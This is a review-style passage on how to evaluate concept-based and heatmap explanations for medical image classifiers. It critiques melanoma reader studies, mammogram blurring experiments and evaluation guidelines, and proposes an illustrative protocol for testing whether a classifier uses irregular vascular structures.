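Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, used this measure in what they describe as the first large reader study of such explanations in dermatology. Their dataset had 3,611 dermoscopic images of biopsied melanomas and nevi from HAM10000. Fourteen dermatologists from several countries explained each lesion's diagnosis by choosing from a list of ten melanoma features and eight nevus features, then outlined each chosen feature in the image. For example, "polymorphous vessels" is a sign of melanoma on the list, and a "monomorphic vascular pattern" is a sign of a nevus. One dermatologist annotated all the images, and the others annotated 200 to 300 lesions each. When annotators chose different features for an image, the researchers kept all of them.

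The researchers then trained a network to predict the features. The model diagnoses melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma features, and a nevus if it doesn't. This makes it a concept bottleneck model in which every melanoma feature has the same weight. The researchers compared the rule with the seven-point checklist, which also requires at least two criteria but gives some of them double weight. The model had a balanced accuracy of 81% on the test images, compared with 80% for an ordinary network trained only on the diagnoses.

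Training also encouraged the network to respond to the places that the dermatologists had outlined. It minimised

L = L_C + 10 × L_A

where L_C is the error in the predicted features. L_A is 1 minus the average Dice overlap between the network's heatmap for each feature and the annotators' outline of it. For outlines, Dice compares areas of the image instead of lists.

The reader study had 116 participants who completed it: 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant. Each diagnosed 15 images, one of them a repeat, in three phases at least two weeks apart:

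1. The clinicians diagnosed the lesions without help, chose features from the same list and outlined them.
2. They diagnosed the same lesions again after seeing the model's diagnosis.
3. They diagnosed them a third time, with the model's diagnosis, its features and the outlines of those features.

The researchers did not tell the participants that the lesions were the same. Seven clinicians from a pilot study joined in the second phase, so comparisons with the first phase cover 109 people.

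### How strong the alignment was

| Comparison | Mean Dice overlap |
|---|---|
| Features: model and clinician, all images | 0.27 |
| Features: model and clinician, both diagnosing melanoma | 0.46 |
| Features: model and clinician, both diagnosing a nevus | 0.23 |
| Features: two clinicians | 0.28 |
| Regions: model and clinician | 0.48 |
| Regions: ordinary network and clinician | 0.39 |

Chanda and colleagues conclude that the model's explanations showed "strong alignment" with the clinicians'. Their best evidence is that the model's features overlapped with clinicians' features about as much as clinicians' features overlapped with each other. Dermatologists disagree about individual criteria, so the model could not agree with all of them.

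But the overlap between two clinicians was only 0.28. The median overlap was close to zero, both between clinicians and between the model and clinicians, so in about half of the comparisons the two lists had no feature in common. The model therefore agreed with clinicians as poorly as clinicians agreed with each other.

Even that may overstate the model's similarity to clinicians, because the averages mix agreement about features with agreement about the diagnosis. The model and the clinician gave the same diagnosis in 871 of the 1,089 comparisons, where the figures in the table imply an average overlap of about 0.33. In the other 218, the overlap must have been below 0.1, which is unsurprising because the list assigns each feature to only one of the two diagnoses. For pairs of clinicians, the paper gives only an overall figure of 0.28. If two clinicians agreed on the diagnosis in 60% of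 comparisons and shared no features in the rest, their overlap when they agreed would be 0.28/0.6, or about 0.47. Clinicians who gave the same diagnosis would then resemble each other considerably more than the model resembled them.

The model's training also limits what the overlap can show, because dermatologists' annotations taught it which features to report and where to find them. The overlap with other dermatologists' explanations on new images shows that a network can learn to reproduce such explanations. It provides no evidence that a network trained only on diagnoses, like the one Lucieri and colleagues studied, would use the same features. Chanda and colleagues deliberately guided the model towards human-like explanations, and they acknowledge that this may stop it from recognising patterns that people don't notice.

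The annotators also knew the diagnosis when they chose the features. The experiments by LeBlanc and by Norman and colleagues showed that a suggested diagnosis can change which features people report. One item on the list, "melanoma simulator", means a nevus that looks like a melanoma, so choosing it depends more on knowing the diagnosis than on anything visible. One annotator chose it for most of the nevi, and it became the model's most common explanation for a nevus. Many of the participants disagreed with it, which probably contributed to the low overlap of 0.23.

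The overlap between regions is higher, but the ordinary network reached 0.39 without being trained on outlines, and training on them added 0.09. A lesion occupies a limited part of the image, so the heatmap of any network that responds mainly to the lesion will partly overlap a dermatologist's outlines. The model's heatmaps were also much more concentrated on the lesion, with an average value inside it 35.9 times the value outside, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. This concentration makes it less likely that the model relied on rulers or the surrounding skin, but as with the coherence loss of Patrício and colleagues, it doesn't show which property of the lesion mattered.

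To test faithfulness, the researchers scrambled the pixels that the heatmap marked as important and measured how much the output changed. If it changes, the output depends on that region. But scrambling a region that contains vessels also removes the pigment around them, so the test can't show that the model's score for vessels depends on the vessels themselves.

Even if the model and a dermatologist listed the same features for every lesion, this would not show that they reached the diagnosis in the same way. The dermatologist may recognise a melanoma by its likeness to an earlier case and then look for features that support the diagnosis, whereas the model predicts the features first and then counts them.

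### Accuracy with and without the explanations

| | No help | Model's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the model's diagnosis improved the clinicians' accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding the explanation improved it by another 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) reviews nine studies of dermatologists with and without a model's help, and the model's help also improved accuracy in all nine. The review includes the melanoma study and shares researchers with it. Such comparisons are uncommon. Allen and colleagues found only six among 130 papers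 on melanoma classifiers from 2019 and 2023.

The clinicians remained less accurate than the model, whose balanced accuracy was 81%. They would probably have done better by copying its diagnosis every time. Anything that persuades clinicians to follow the model more often will therefore tend to raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. A better sign of a useful explanation would be that clinicians followed correct advice more often and wrong advice less often.

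There was no sign of this pattern in the study. Clinicians' agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 percentage points when they saw the explanations. The increase was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in overreliance to a substantial increase.

### Confidence and trust

After each diagnosis, the clinicians rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and in the second and third phases they also rated their trust in the model. Chanda and colleagues report that the explanations raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, and that both increases were highly significant.

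These percentages overstate the effects. The averages in the paper imply that mean trust rose from about 6.72 to 6.95 and mean confidence from about 7.52 to 7.78. Each increase is roughly a quarter of a point, or 3.5%. The higher percentages are probably averages of the relative change for each image, which give extra weight to low ratings. If a clinician's trust rises from 2 to 4 for one image and falls from 4 to 2 for another, the relative changes of +100% and −50% average to +25%, although mean trust is still 3.

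Clinicians' trust in a diagnosis depended much more on whether they agreed with it than on how certain the model was. Mean trust was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they didn't. In the third phase, the explanations showed whether the model had found "strong evidence" of any feature, but mean trust was 6.95 when it had and 6.96 when it hadn't. Clinicians who used that information well would have trusted the uncertain diagnoses less.

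The researchers also tested whether clinicians trusted the model more when its features overlapped with those they had chosen in the first phase. The rank correlation between overlap and trust was 0.23 when clinician and model both diagnosed melanoma, −0.1 when both diagnosed a nevus, and 0.087 across both diagnoses. Dermatologists therefore seem to trust a melanoma diagnosis slightly more when the model gives the same reasons they did. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but a program that added plausible features after making its diagnosis would produce the same result.

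### The eye-tracking study

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) again compared showing dermatologists an AI's diagnosis alone with showing them its explanation as well, this time recording where they looked. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, eight of melanomas and eight of nevi, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with the explanation too. The researchers tracked the eyes of 51 participants with a webcam and those of the other 25 with a more precise wearable device.

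| Group | Diagnosis alone | With explanation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam (51) | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| Worn device (25) | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |
| All (76) | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |

Balanced accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points overall. With eight lesions of each kind, one additional correct diagnosis adds 6.25 points, so the gain equals slightly less than half a correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain among those who wore the device was similar to that in the webcam group, so it may have been statistically non-significant only because the group was small.

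Chanda and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why this study found a significant gain and the 2024 study didn't. The new model was more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. It presented only its most confident explanation, while the earlier model also presented weaker ones. The dermatologists also had less to do because they no longer rated their confidence and trust. All three reasons are reasonable, but the study didn't vary these factors separately.

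The difference between the two results could easily have arisen by chance, even though only the 2025 gain is significant. The reported p-values imply standard errors of about 0.9 points for the 2024 gain of 0.9 points and about 1.1 points for the 2025 gain of 2.8 points. The gains differ by 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.4. Together, the studies suggest that such explanations may improve accuracy by a point or two.

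Some of that improvement may come from the order of the phases. In both studies, every participant saw the explanations last, on lesions they had already diagnosed with the model's help. The researchers cite experiments in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before, so memory of particular lesions probably had little effect. But the dermatologists could have become more familiar with the task or the model. A study in which half the participants saw the explanations first would separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the order.

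The gain could also have come from the dermatologists being more willing to follow the model when they saw explanations. In the cases with eye-tracking data, they agreed with the model 644 times out of 753 (86%) without the explanations and 658 times (87%) with them. Since the model was right more often than the dermatologists, agreeing with it slightly more often would tend to raise their accuracy, whatever the explanations contained.

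Eye movements provide some evidence about effort. Dermatologists made more fixations (brief pauses of the eyes on one point) when they disagreed with the model.

| Mean fixations per image | Diagnosis alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the model | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists seem to have looked more closely at a lesion when the model contradicted them, with or without an explanation. The explanations did not reduce the number of fixations, partly because they gave the dermatologists more to look at. The researchers point out that they can't tell from the recordings why someone looked at a particular place.

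A change in the model's design matters more for whether it reasons like a dermatologist. The 2024 model derived its diagnosis from the features it predicted, while the 2025 model predicts the diagnosis and the features separately. Correcting a feature would therefore leave the diagnosis unchanged, as with MedCBR. The researchers made this change so that the model could also learn from images without annotations. The explanations may still describe the lesion accurately, and dermatologists may find them helpful. But only the 2025 study found a significant gain in accuracy, and its explanations were less closely connected to the diagnosis.

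### Blurring the same mammograms for radiologists and networks

Clinicians may not know how they reached a diagnosis, which limits what researchers can learn by asking them for their reasons. Researchers can instead change an image in the same way for clinicians and models, and compare how their diagnoses change. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020) did this for breast cancer screening.

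The researchers blurred mammograms, which removes fine detail and leaves broad shapes and brightness. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 examinations once. For each reading, the researchers picked one of nine levels of blur at random, from none to severe. Five networks with the same design but different random starting points made predictions for every examination at every level.

Since each radiologist saw each examination at only one level, the researchers needed a statistical model to estimate the effect of the blur. They assumed that the probability of a reader calling a breast malignant is

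P = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

where σ converts the sum into a probability. The term b depends on the type of lesion, μ on the examination and ν on the reader's own tendency to report cancer in that type of lesion. That leaves γ, the effect of a given level of blur on that type of lesion, which is what the researchers wanted to compare. They also measured how well each group's predictions separated cancers from other cases.

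The results differed between two kinds of lesion. Blurring made both the radiologists and the networks worse at recognising malignant microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium that radiologists often have to enlarge to see clearly. The radiologists got steadily worse as mild blur increased, then levelled off. Mild blur had little effect on the networks, but severe blur made them worse. This suggests that the radiologists and the networks were using detail of different sizes.

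Soft tissue lesions include masses and distortions of the surrounding tissue. Blurring hardly affected the radiologists' diagnoses of these lesions, but it made the networks less confident and less accurate. The networks therefore relied on fine detail that the radiologists didn't need.

The difference in soft tissue lesions disappeared when the researchers combined the two types. To see how this can happen, suppose blurring lowers the radiologists' accuracy by 20 points for microcalcifications and by 0 for soft tissue lesions, and lowers the networks' accuracy by 10 points for each. If the two types are equally common, both groups lose 10 points on average and appear to respond identically. Comparing dermatologists with a melanoma classifier over all lesions could similarly hide a difference, such as one that occurs only on lesions with visible vessels.

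Makino and colleagues also examined where the networks found the detail. Seven radiologists outlined up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image from 120 of the examinations. The researchers then blurred either the inside or the outside of these regions. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring the inside had a smaller effect. The networks apparently used detail scattered over areas that the radiologists did not consider suspicious. This is stronger evidence than the overlap between an outline and a heatmap, because the researchers changed the image and observed the effect on the output.

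The networks had been trained on sharp images, and this alone may explain their errors on blurred ones. To check this, the researchers trained new networks on blurred images. These separated malignant soft tissue lesions from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. Fine detail was therefore unnecessary for this task, and the difference from radiologists depended partly on the training images. For microcalcifications, training on blurred images helped only a little, which suggests that the blur had removed information the networks needed.

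The researchers call the fine detail in soft tissue lesions "spurious" because the radiologists managed without it. That doesn't quite follow, since a useful sign remains useful even when there is another to rely on. The researchers hypothesize that the networks responded to the borders of the lesions and the radiologists to their bright interiors. Borders can be real evidence, but dense breast tissue often hides them, so a network that depended on them would be unreliable for some patients. The hypothesis fits poorly with the finding that most of the effect on the networks came from blurring outside the suspicious regions, because the borders should mostly lie inside or along the edge of those regions. The study included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, which may be too few to settle the question.

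There is similar evidence from pathology. Kimeswenger and colleagues, cited in the eye-tracking study by Chanda and colleagues, recorded where pathologists looked on microscope slides of basal cell carcinoma and found that a network recognised the tumours from different patterns. Both results show that a network can diagnose cancer in ways that clinicians don't, but neither shows that melanoma classifiers differ from dermatologists.

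### Results from other specialties

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. Most of these studies used heatmaps or similar methods, and only six used concept-based explanations. Thirty-three had ten or fewer evaluators. The reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk.

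Of the 33 studies that measured trust or confidence directly, 24 reported an improvement, as did 23 of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions. The second count mixes the effect of explanations with the effect of the model's diagnosis. For example, the reviewers list an increase in neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, but their own description of the study shows that almost all of the increase came from the model's diagnosis.

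The table gives four of the studies with a low risk of bias, as Ud Din and colleagues describe them.

| Setting | Clinicians | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 35 neurosurgeons | Accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the diagnosis and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The last increase was not significant. |
| Emergency department | 45 physicians | Despite an accurate model and heatmaps, the physicians did not change their diagnoses during real clinical work. |
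| Breast cancer | 28 clinicians | More detailed explanations were harder to understand, had no effect on trust and made diagnoses worse. |
| Obstetric ultrasound | 46 clinicians at six hospitals | Clinicians found outlines of the relevant structures useful in 72.4% of cases. |

The brain MRI study had the same three conditions as the 2024 melanoma study and a very similar result, even though one study used heatmaps and the other used named features. In the MRI study, the gain was 5.2 points from the diagnosis and 0.8 from the explanation. The ultrasound study is the only one of the four that used concept-based explanations, but its result is a rating of usefulness, which doesn't show whether the explanations affected accuracy.

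Ratings can be misleading even about whether clinicians understand an explanation. In another of the low-risk studies, 27 ophthalmologists evaluated six kinds of output and often misjudged how well they understood them. The review's largest study compared counterfactual images with two kinds of heatmap. Its 118 participants preferred the counterfactual images and reported trusting them more. The reviewers describe these participants as non-experts, but appear to include them in the review's total of 861 clinicians.

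The reviewers cautiously conclude that example-based and concept-based explanations seem to help clinicians' decisions more than heatmaps do. The review covers just six concept-based studies, some of which measured only opinions, so its conclusion is more a reason to run further trials than a finding about concepts.

### Explanations of faulty models

Explanations matter most when the model is wrong, because a clinician who recognises a bad reason could reject the diagnosis. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but participants saw only correct advice, so anyone who followed it more often became more accurate.

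Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how a faulty model affects clinicians' diagnoses. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to the magazine The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the descriptions came with a model's predictions. Some of the models were systematically biased, for example by basing a diagnosis on an irrelevant characteristic of the patient.

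Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% higher with predictions and explanations from an ordinary model than without any help, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The summary in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that predictions from biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3% and that explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

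These explanations failed even though they accurately showed what the model relied on. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so a clinician who understood them had good reason to distrust the diagnosis. They may have failed partly because a highlighted area of an X-ray doesn't name the property that the model responded to. The words "low bone density" beside a diagnosis of pneumonia might have been a clearer warning. The trial didn't test this, and a concept-based explanation could give that warning only if someone had included bone density among its concepts.

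Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that directly tested whether explanations affect clinicians' tendency to accept wrong predictions. Two reported harm, and in one of these, clinicians accepted 86% of the diagnoses that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. One study found no effect, and another found that explanations increased confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. The remaining two reported a benefit, and both tested systems designed specifically to discourage uncritical acceptance, in one case by presenting contrasting explanations.

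## How to design an evaluation for medical use

An explanation that clinicians like, or that makes them slightly more accurate, can still misrepresent what a classifier computes. An evaluation should start with what the explanation is for, because that determines whether such an error matters.

### Three purposes

A regulator auditing a melanoma classifier before release wants to know which features affect its output across many lesions, including features no one expected, such as surgical ink. The explanation has to be faithful to the model, but it doesn't have to make medical sense or be quick to understand, because the auditors can spend days on it.

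A dermatologist deciding whether to remove a lesion has only minutes and needs information about that particular lesion. She can't tell from a TCAV score of 0.8 whether her patient's lesion is among the 80% with a positive sensitivity. The relevant evidence is a trial showing that clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

A researcher looking for new signs of melanoma needs to show that a candidate sign predicts melanoma in new patients at other hospitals. Agreement with dermatologists is a poor test of a new sign because they don't use it yet.

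In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) similarly distinguish global explanations, which help with science and detecting bias, from local ones, which justify a single decision. They also argue that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the system well enough to trust it. Explanations help when no one can fully specify the problem, such as when no one can list every situation in which the system might fail.

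### Tests with experts, with other people and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into three levels:

- In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task, or a shortened version of it. For a melanoma classifier, dermatologists would diagnose lesions with and without the explanation.
- In human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the classifier's output from the explanation, whether or not that output is correct.
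- In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers calculate a substitute measure, such as the accuracy of a concept vector on held-back images.

Each level needs a baseline. If a classifier calls 80% of lesions nevi, a participant who always predicts "nevus" will match its output 80% of the time without reading any explanation. For tests with experts, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the explanation with one written by a person.

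Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests that don't involve people most appropriate once human experiments have validated the measure. Accuracy on held-back images doesn't meet that condition for concept vectors, since Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues reached 74% accuracy without any examples of the concept.

The levels describe who takes part in a test, not what it measures. Asking dermatologists to choose between two explanations tests plausibility, however expert they are, while a test without people can provide good evidence of faithfulness. Even a successful trial on the real task doesn't establish faithfulness, because clinicians might benefit from a list of visible features even if the classifier never used them.

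### What medical guidance requires

Few medical studies have combined technical tests with clinicians' judgments. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) reports that, of 102 papers that proposed or applied explanation methods in medical imaging, 35% used only computed measures, 8% used a study with physicians, and 5% used both.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, put faithfulness, which they call truthfulness, before plausibility. Developers can test faithfulness by removing features in order of their stated importance and measuring how the model's performance changes, or by using synthetic images for which they know the right answer. Plausibility should also be informative, so explanations should look reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when it is wrong. If clinicians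 rate explanations 4.1 out of 5 on average when the diagnosis is correct and 4.0 when it is wrong, the explanations are plausible but hardly help anyone notice a mistake. Jin and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on two medical tasks and found that none met either requirement. The guidelines also apply to concept-based explanations, but the negative result doesn't, because the study did not test them.

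*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) also calls for a test of faithfulness. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but the paper proposes a framework, not regulatory requirements. It recommends checking first whether explanations stay similar when the image changes slightly, then whether they match experts' annotations, then whether they are faithful, and finally whether they help clinicians. One faithfulness test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned.

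For an audit, it is safer to test faithfulness before plausibility, as Jin and colleagues propose. If developers first compared heatmaps with experts' annotations and discarded those that didn't match, they would discard a heatmap that correctly shows the model relying on surgical ink before testing its faithfulness. Lago and colleagues themselves recommend assessing plausibility and faithfulness independently.

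The CLIX-M checklist relies more on clinicians' approval. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 items for developers to report. Clinicians rate explanations on four-point scales for relevance, coherence with medical knowledge and usefulness for action. The "correctness" item compares explanations with a ground truth, for example by checking whether a heatmap covers the relevant region. By that measure, an explanation that accurately reports a classifier's reliance on ink would be incorrect. The checklist also includes technical items, such as how much explanations vary when developers retrain the model. However, it only requires developers to discuss causal validity, and no item requires a test of faithfulness.

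*Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of blood sugar prediction in diabetes, illustrates the risk. Clinicians compared the model's decision paths with standard protocols, and the researchers checked its thresholds against published evidence. They concluded that the patterns reflected real mechanisms rather than coincidental correlations, and that this satisfied CLIX-M's plausibility requirement. The review may well show that the patterns are plausible, but agreement with a protocol can't rule out coincidence in the data. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* reports that CLIX-M still needs testing in clinical settings, and found no validated instrument that covers both technical fidelity and clinical relevance.

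The 2026 recommendations for computational pathology by Innani and colleagues require developers to alter the image before claiming that a feature influences the output. They also recommend checking the regions a model associates with a concept against experts' annotations, and repeating the comparison at other institutions. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk. A heatmap might be enough for a program that sorts slides before a pathologist reads them, but high-risk uses should require several methods and tests across sites.

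| Guidance | Test of faithfulness | Clinicians' part |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Required before plausibility | Judging whether explanations are clear, relevant and informative about errors |
| Lago and colleagues | Required after consistency and plausibility | Doing the task with and without the explanation |
| Brankovic and colleagues | Not required | Rating relevance, coherence and usefulness for action |
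| Innani and colleagues | Required before any causal claim | Annotating concepts and judging clinical meaning |

### A protocol for irregular vascular structures

None of this guidance gives numerical limits for a feature like irregular vessels, and Lago and colleagues leave thresholds to each application. The limits in the protocol below are therefore illustrative. Researchers would have to justify their own and publish them before collecting data.

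| Step | Failure it detects | Outcome measure | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded annotation | The name doesn't pick out one feature | Kappa between annotators, and reliability of their average label | Reliability of at least 0.80 |
| Vector checks | The vector represents pigmentation or redness | AUC for separating irregular from regular vessels in matched lesions | Lower 95% limit above 0.70, and no other concept's vector above 0.60 |
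| Controls | The method misses vessels, or finds them in a classifier that learned nothing | Standardised margin | Every vessel control exceeds all of at least 19 null classifiers |
| Rating of edits | The edit changes other features | How often ratings of each criterion change, compared with a sham edit | Vessels at least 50 percentage points more often, others at most 5 |
| Shared edits | The classifier ignores vessels or weights them differently | Change in the log-odds of melanoma, relative to another feature | Same direction as clinicians, and a relative weight within the middle 90% of theirs |
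| Ceiling and chance | Agreement is no better than guessing, or below what clinicians achieve | Normalised agreement | At least 0.80, with at least 0.10 between chance and the ceiling |
| Reader trial | The explanation makes wrong advice more persuasive | Acceptance of correct and wrong advice | Upper 95% limit for the rise in accepted wrong advice below 5 percentage points |

### Labels and vectors

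Several dermatologists label the vessels in each lesion as absent, regular or irregular, without seeing the diagnosis, the classifier's output or each other's labels. They can still form their own impressions of the diagnosis. To measure how much such impressions affect the labels, the researchers could attach randomly chosen diagnoses to extra images, much as LeBlanc did with photographs of patients, and check whether annotators report irregular vessels more often when the suggested diagnosis is melanoma.

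The number of annotators can follow from their agreement. If r is the reliability of one annotator's labels, the reliability of the average of k annotators is approximately

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues found a kappa of 0.37 for irregular vessels. If we use this as r, the average of five annotators' ratings has a reliability of 1.85/2.48, or about 0.75, which fails the rule. With seven annotators, the reliability is 2.59/3.22, or about 0.80, which just passes. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the annotators share, which is another reason to test for the influence of a suggested diagnosis.

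To check the vector, the researchers train it with regular vessels as the negatives and test it on new pairs of lesions. One lesion in each pair has irregular vessels and the other has regular ones, but they match on diagnosis, redness and the other six criteria. If a pigmentation vector also separates the two, the pairs still differ in pigment and the result for vessels is hard to interpret. Derm7pt has too few lesions with vessels for this test, so the researchers would need new images. If the vector fails these checks, they can't base a claim on its TCAV score, but they can still test the classifier by editing images.

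### Controls and edited images

The editing method must find vessels in matched controls, which are classifiers trained to detect them, and must not find them in null classifiers trained on shuffled melanoma labels. Rahman and colleagues found that a ranking of features could not reliably distinguish the two, so they calculated a standardised margin:

margin = (effect of the target feature − largest effect of any other feature) / standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real images

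Suppose changing the vessels raises a control's logit by 6, the next strongest feature raises it by 2, and the standard deviation is 4. The margin is (6 − 2) / 4 = 1. A null classifier might respond by 0.05 to vessels and 0.04 to pigmentation, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Vessels still rank first, but the margin is only 0.08. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, all eight vessel controls had larger margins than any null classifier. They introduced the measure after seeing their main results, so a new study should specify it beforehand.

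The number of null classifiers limits the strength of the conclusion. If a melanoma classifier responds more strongly than all n of them, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/(n + 1). With the 18 that Rahman and colleagues trained, the lowest possible probability is 1/19, or 0.053. A researcher needs 19 null classifiers to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01.

Rahman and colleagues wrote each rule into their code before the run that tested it. For the second set of controls, the program also printed a digital fingerprint of the rule, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the text. They did not register the rules with an outside body, which would have let readers verify the dates independently.

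Innani and colleagues recommend realistic edits, such as filling an area with neighbouring tissue, because a black patch can disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the missing feature. For the melanoma classifier, researchers could make three versions of each lesion image: one without vessels, one with regular vessels instead of irregular ones, and one with a sham edit that alters a patch of similar size without changing any feature. Dermatologists who know nothing about the edits would then rate all seven criteria in each image, one image at a time in random order.

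The sham edits are necessary because a dermatologist won't always give the same rating twice. If ratings of pigmentation change in 12% of sham pairs and 14% of vessel pairs, the vessel edit probably has little effect on pigmentation. The researchers should decide which edits to keep before running the classifier on them, so that they can't choose the ones that give the answer they want.

### The same edits for clinicians and classifier

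Another group of dermatologists estimates the probability of melanoma for the edited and unedited lesions. Each dermatologist sees only one version of each lesion, so she can't guess the experiment's purpose by comparing versions. The classifier processes the same images.

A probability already near 0 or 1 can't move much further in that direction, so the researchers convert probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which for a two-class classifier is the difference between the logits. They also edit a second feature, such as a blue-whitish veil, using a method that has passed the same rating test. They then divide the effect of vessels by the effect of the veil to adjust for a classifier that gives more extreme probabilities than people do.

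| | Before the edit | Vessels removed | Veil removed | Vessel effect / veil effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 60% | 40% (−0.81) | 35% (−1.02) | 0.79 |
| Classifier | 90% | 87% (−0.30) | 80% (−0.81) | 0.37 |

The figures are invented, and the brackets give the change in log-odds. The classifier and the dermatologists respond to vessels in the same direction, so they match in features. But the classifier gives vessels less than half as much weight relative to the veil as the dermatologists do. Whether it fails the rule depends on how much individual dermatologists differ. If their ratios of vessel weight to veil weight range from 0.3 to 1.4, the classifier's ratio of 0.37 is within normal expert practice.

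A classifier may use vessels even if the study finds no statistically significant response, because the study may be too small to detect one. To claim that the classifier ignores vessels, researchers should specify the largest effect they would consider negligible, such as 0.1 in log-odds, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

For explanations that list features, the comparison needs a ceiling and a chance level:

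normalised agreement = (model with clinicians − chance) / (clinicians with each other − chance)

To estimate chance agreement, the researchers shuffle the model's explanations among lesions with the same diagnosis. Shuffling across diagnoses would make the estimate too low, because some features occur with only one diagnosis. In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study, the average overlap was 0.27 between the model and clinicians and 0.28 between clinicians. If shuffling gave 0.22, the normalised agreement would seem high at 0.05/0.06, or 0.83. But because the ceiling would be only 0.06 above chance, a drop in the model's overlap from 0.27 to 0.25 would reduce the result to 0.50. Under the protocol's rule, such a comparison would count as uninformative.

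### A reader trial with wrong advice

The final step tests whether the explanation helps dermatologists diagnose lesions. The researchers randomly assign dermatologists to see the classifier's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with its explanation, or the diagnosis with a list of features that another dermatologist saw in the lesion. The third group provides the human baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend. If the third group does as well as the second, the explanation's benefit probably comes from pointing out visible features, and its information about the classifier's computation adds little.

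Each dermatologist might diagnose 60 lesions, including 15 that the classifier gets wrong. Most of these errors should be the classifier's own, because randomly reversed diagnoses would often be easy to spot. A few could come from a deliberately biased classifier, as in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. The lesions should come from past patients with a confirmed diagnosis, so that wrong advice can't harm anyone.

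Accuracy alone isn't enough. Suppose the explanation changes how often dermatologists accept advice as follows.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 73.75% |
| With explanation | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 75% |

With two possible diagnoses, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, so accuracy with the explanation is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 75%. The dermatologists became more accurate but worse at distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice. If the classifier were right 90% of the time, as it might be in ordinary practice, the gain in accuracy would appear even larger, at 3.5 points instead of 1.25. The trial should therefore report separately how often dermatologists accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

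The explanations in Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study would fail the protocol's rule, because the upper limit for the increase in accepted wrong diagnoses was 10.9 points. Failing would mean that the study was too small to rule out an increase that the researchers had agreed in advance was too large. It wouldn't prove that the explanations were harmful.

### Skin tone, sites and devices

A classifier can pass the whole protocol on one population and fail on another. Vessels stand out less against darker skin, so annotators might miss them more often, and a vector learned mostly from light skin might not represent vessels on darker skin at all. The researchers should therefore report separately, for each range of skin tones, the agreement, the effect of the edits and the acceptance of wrong advice.

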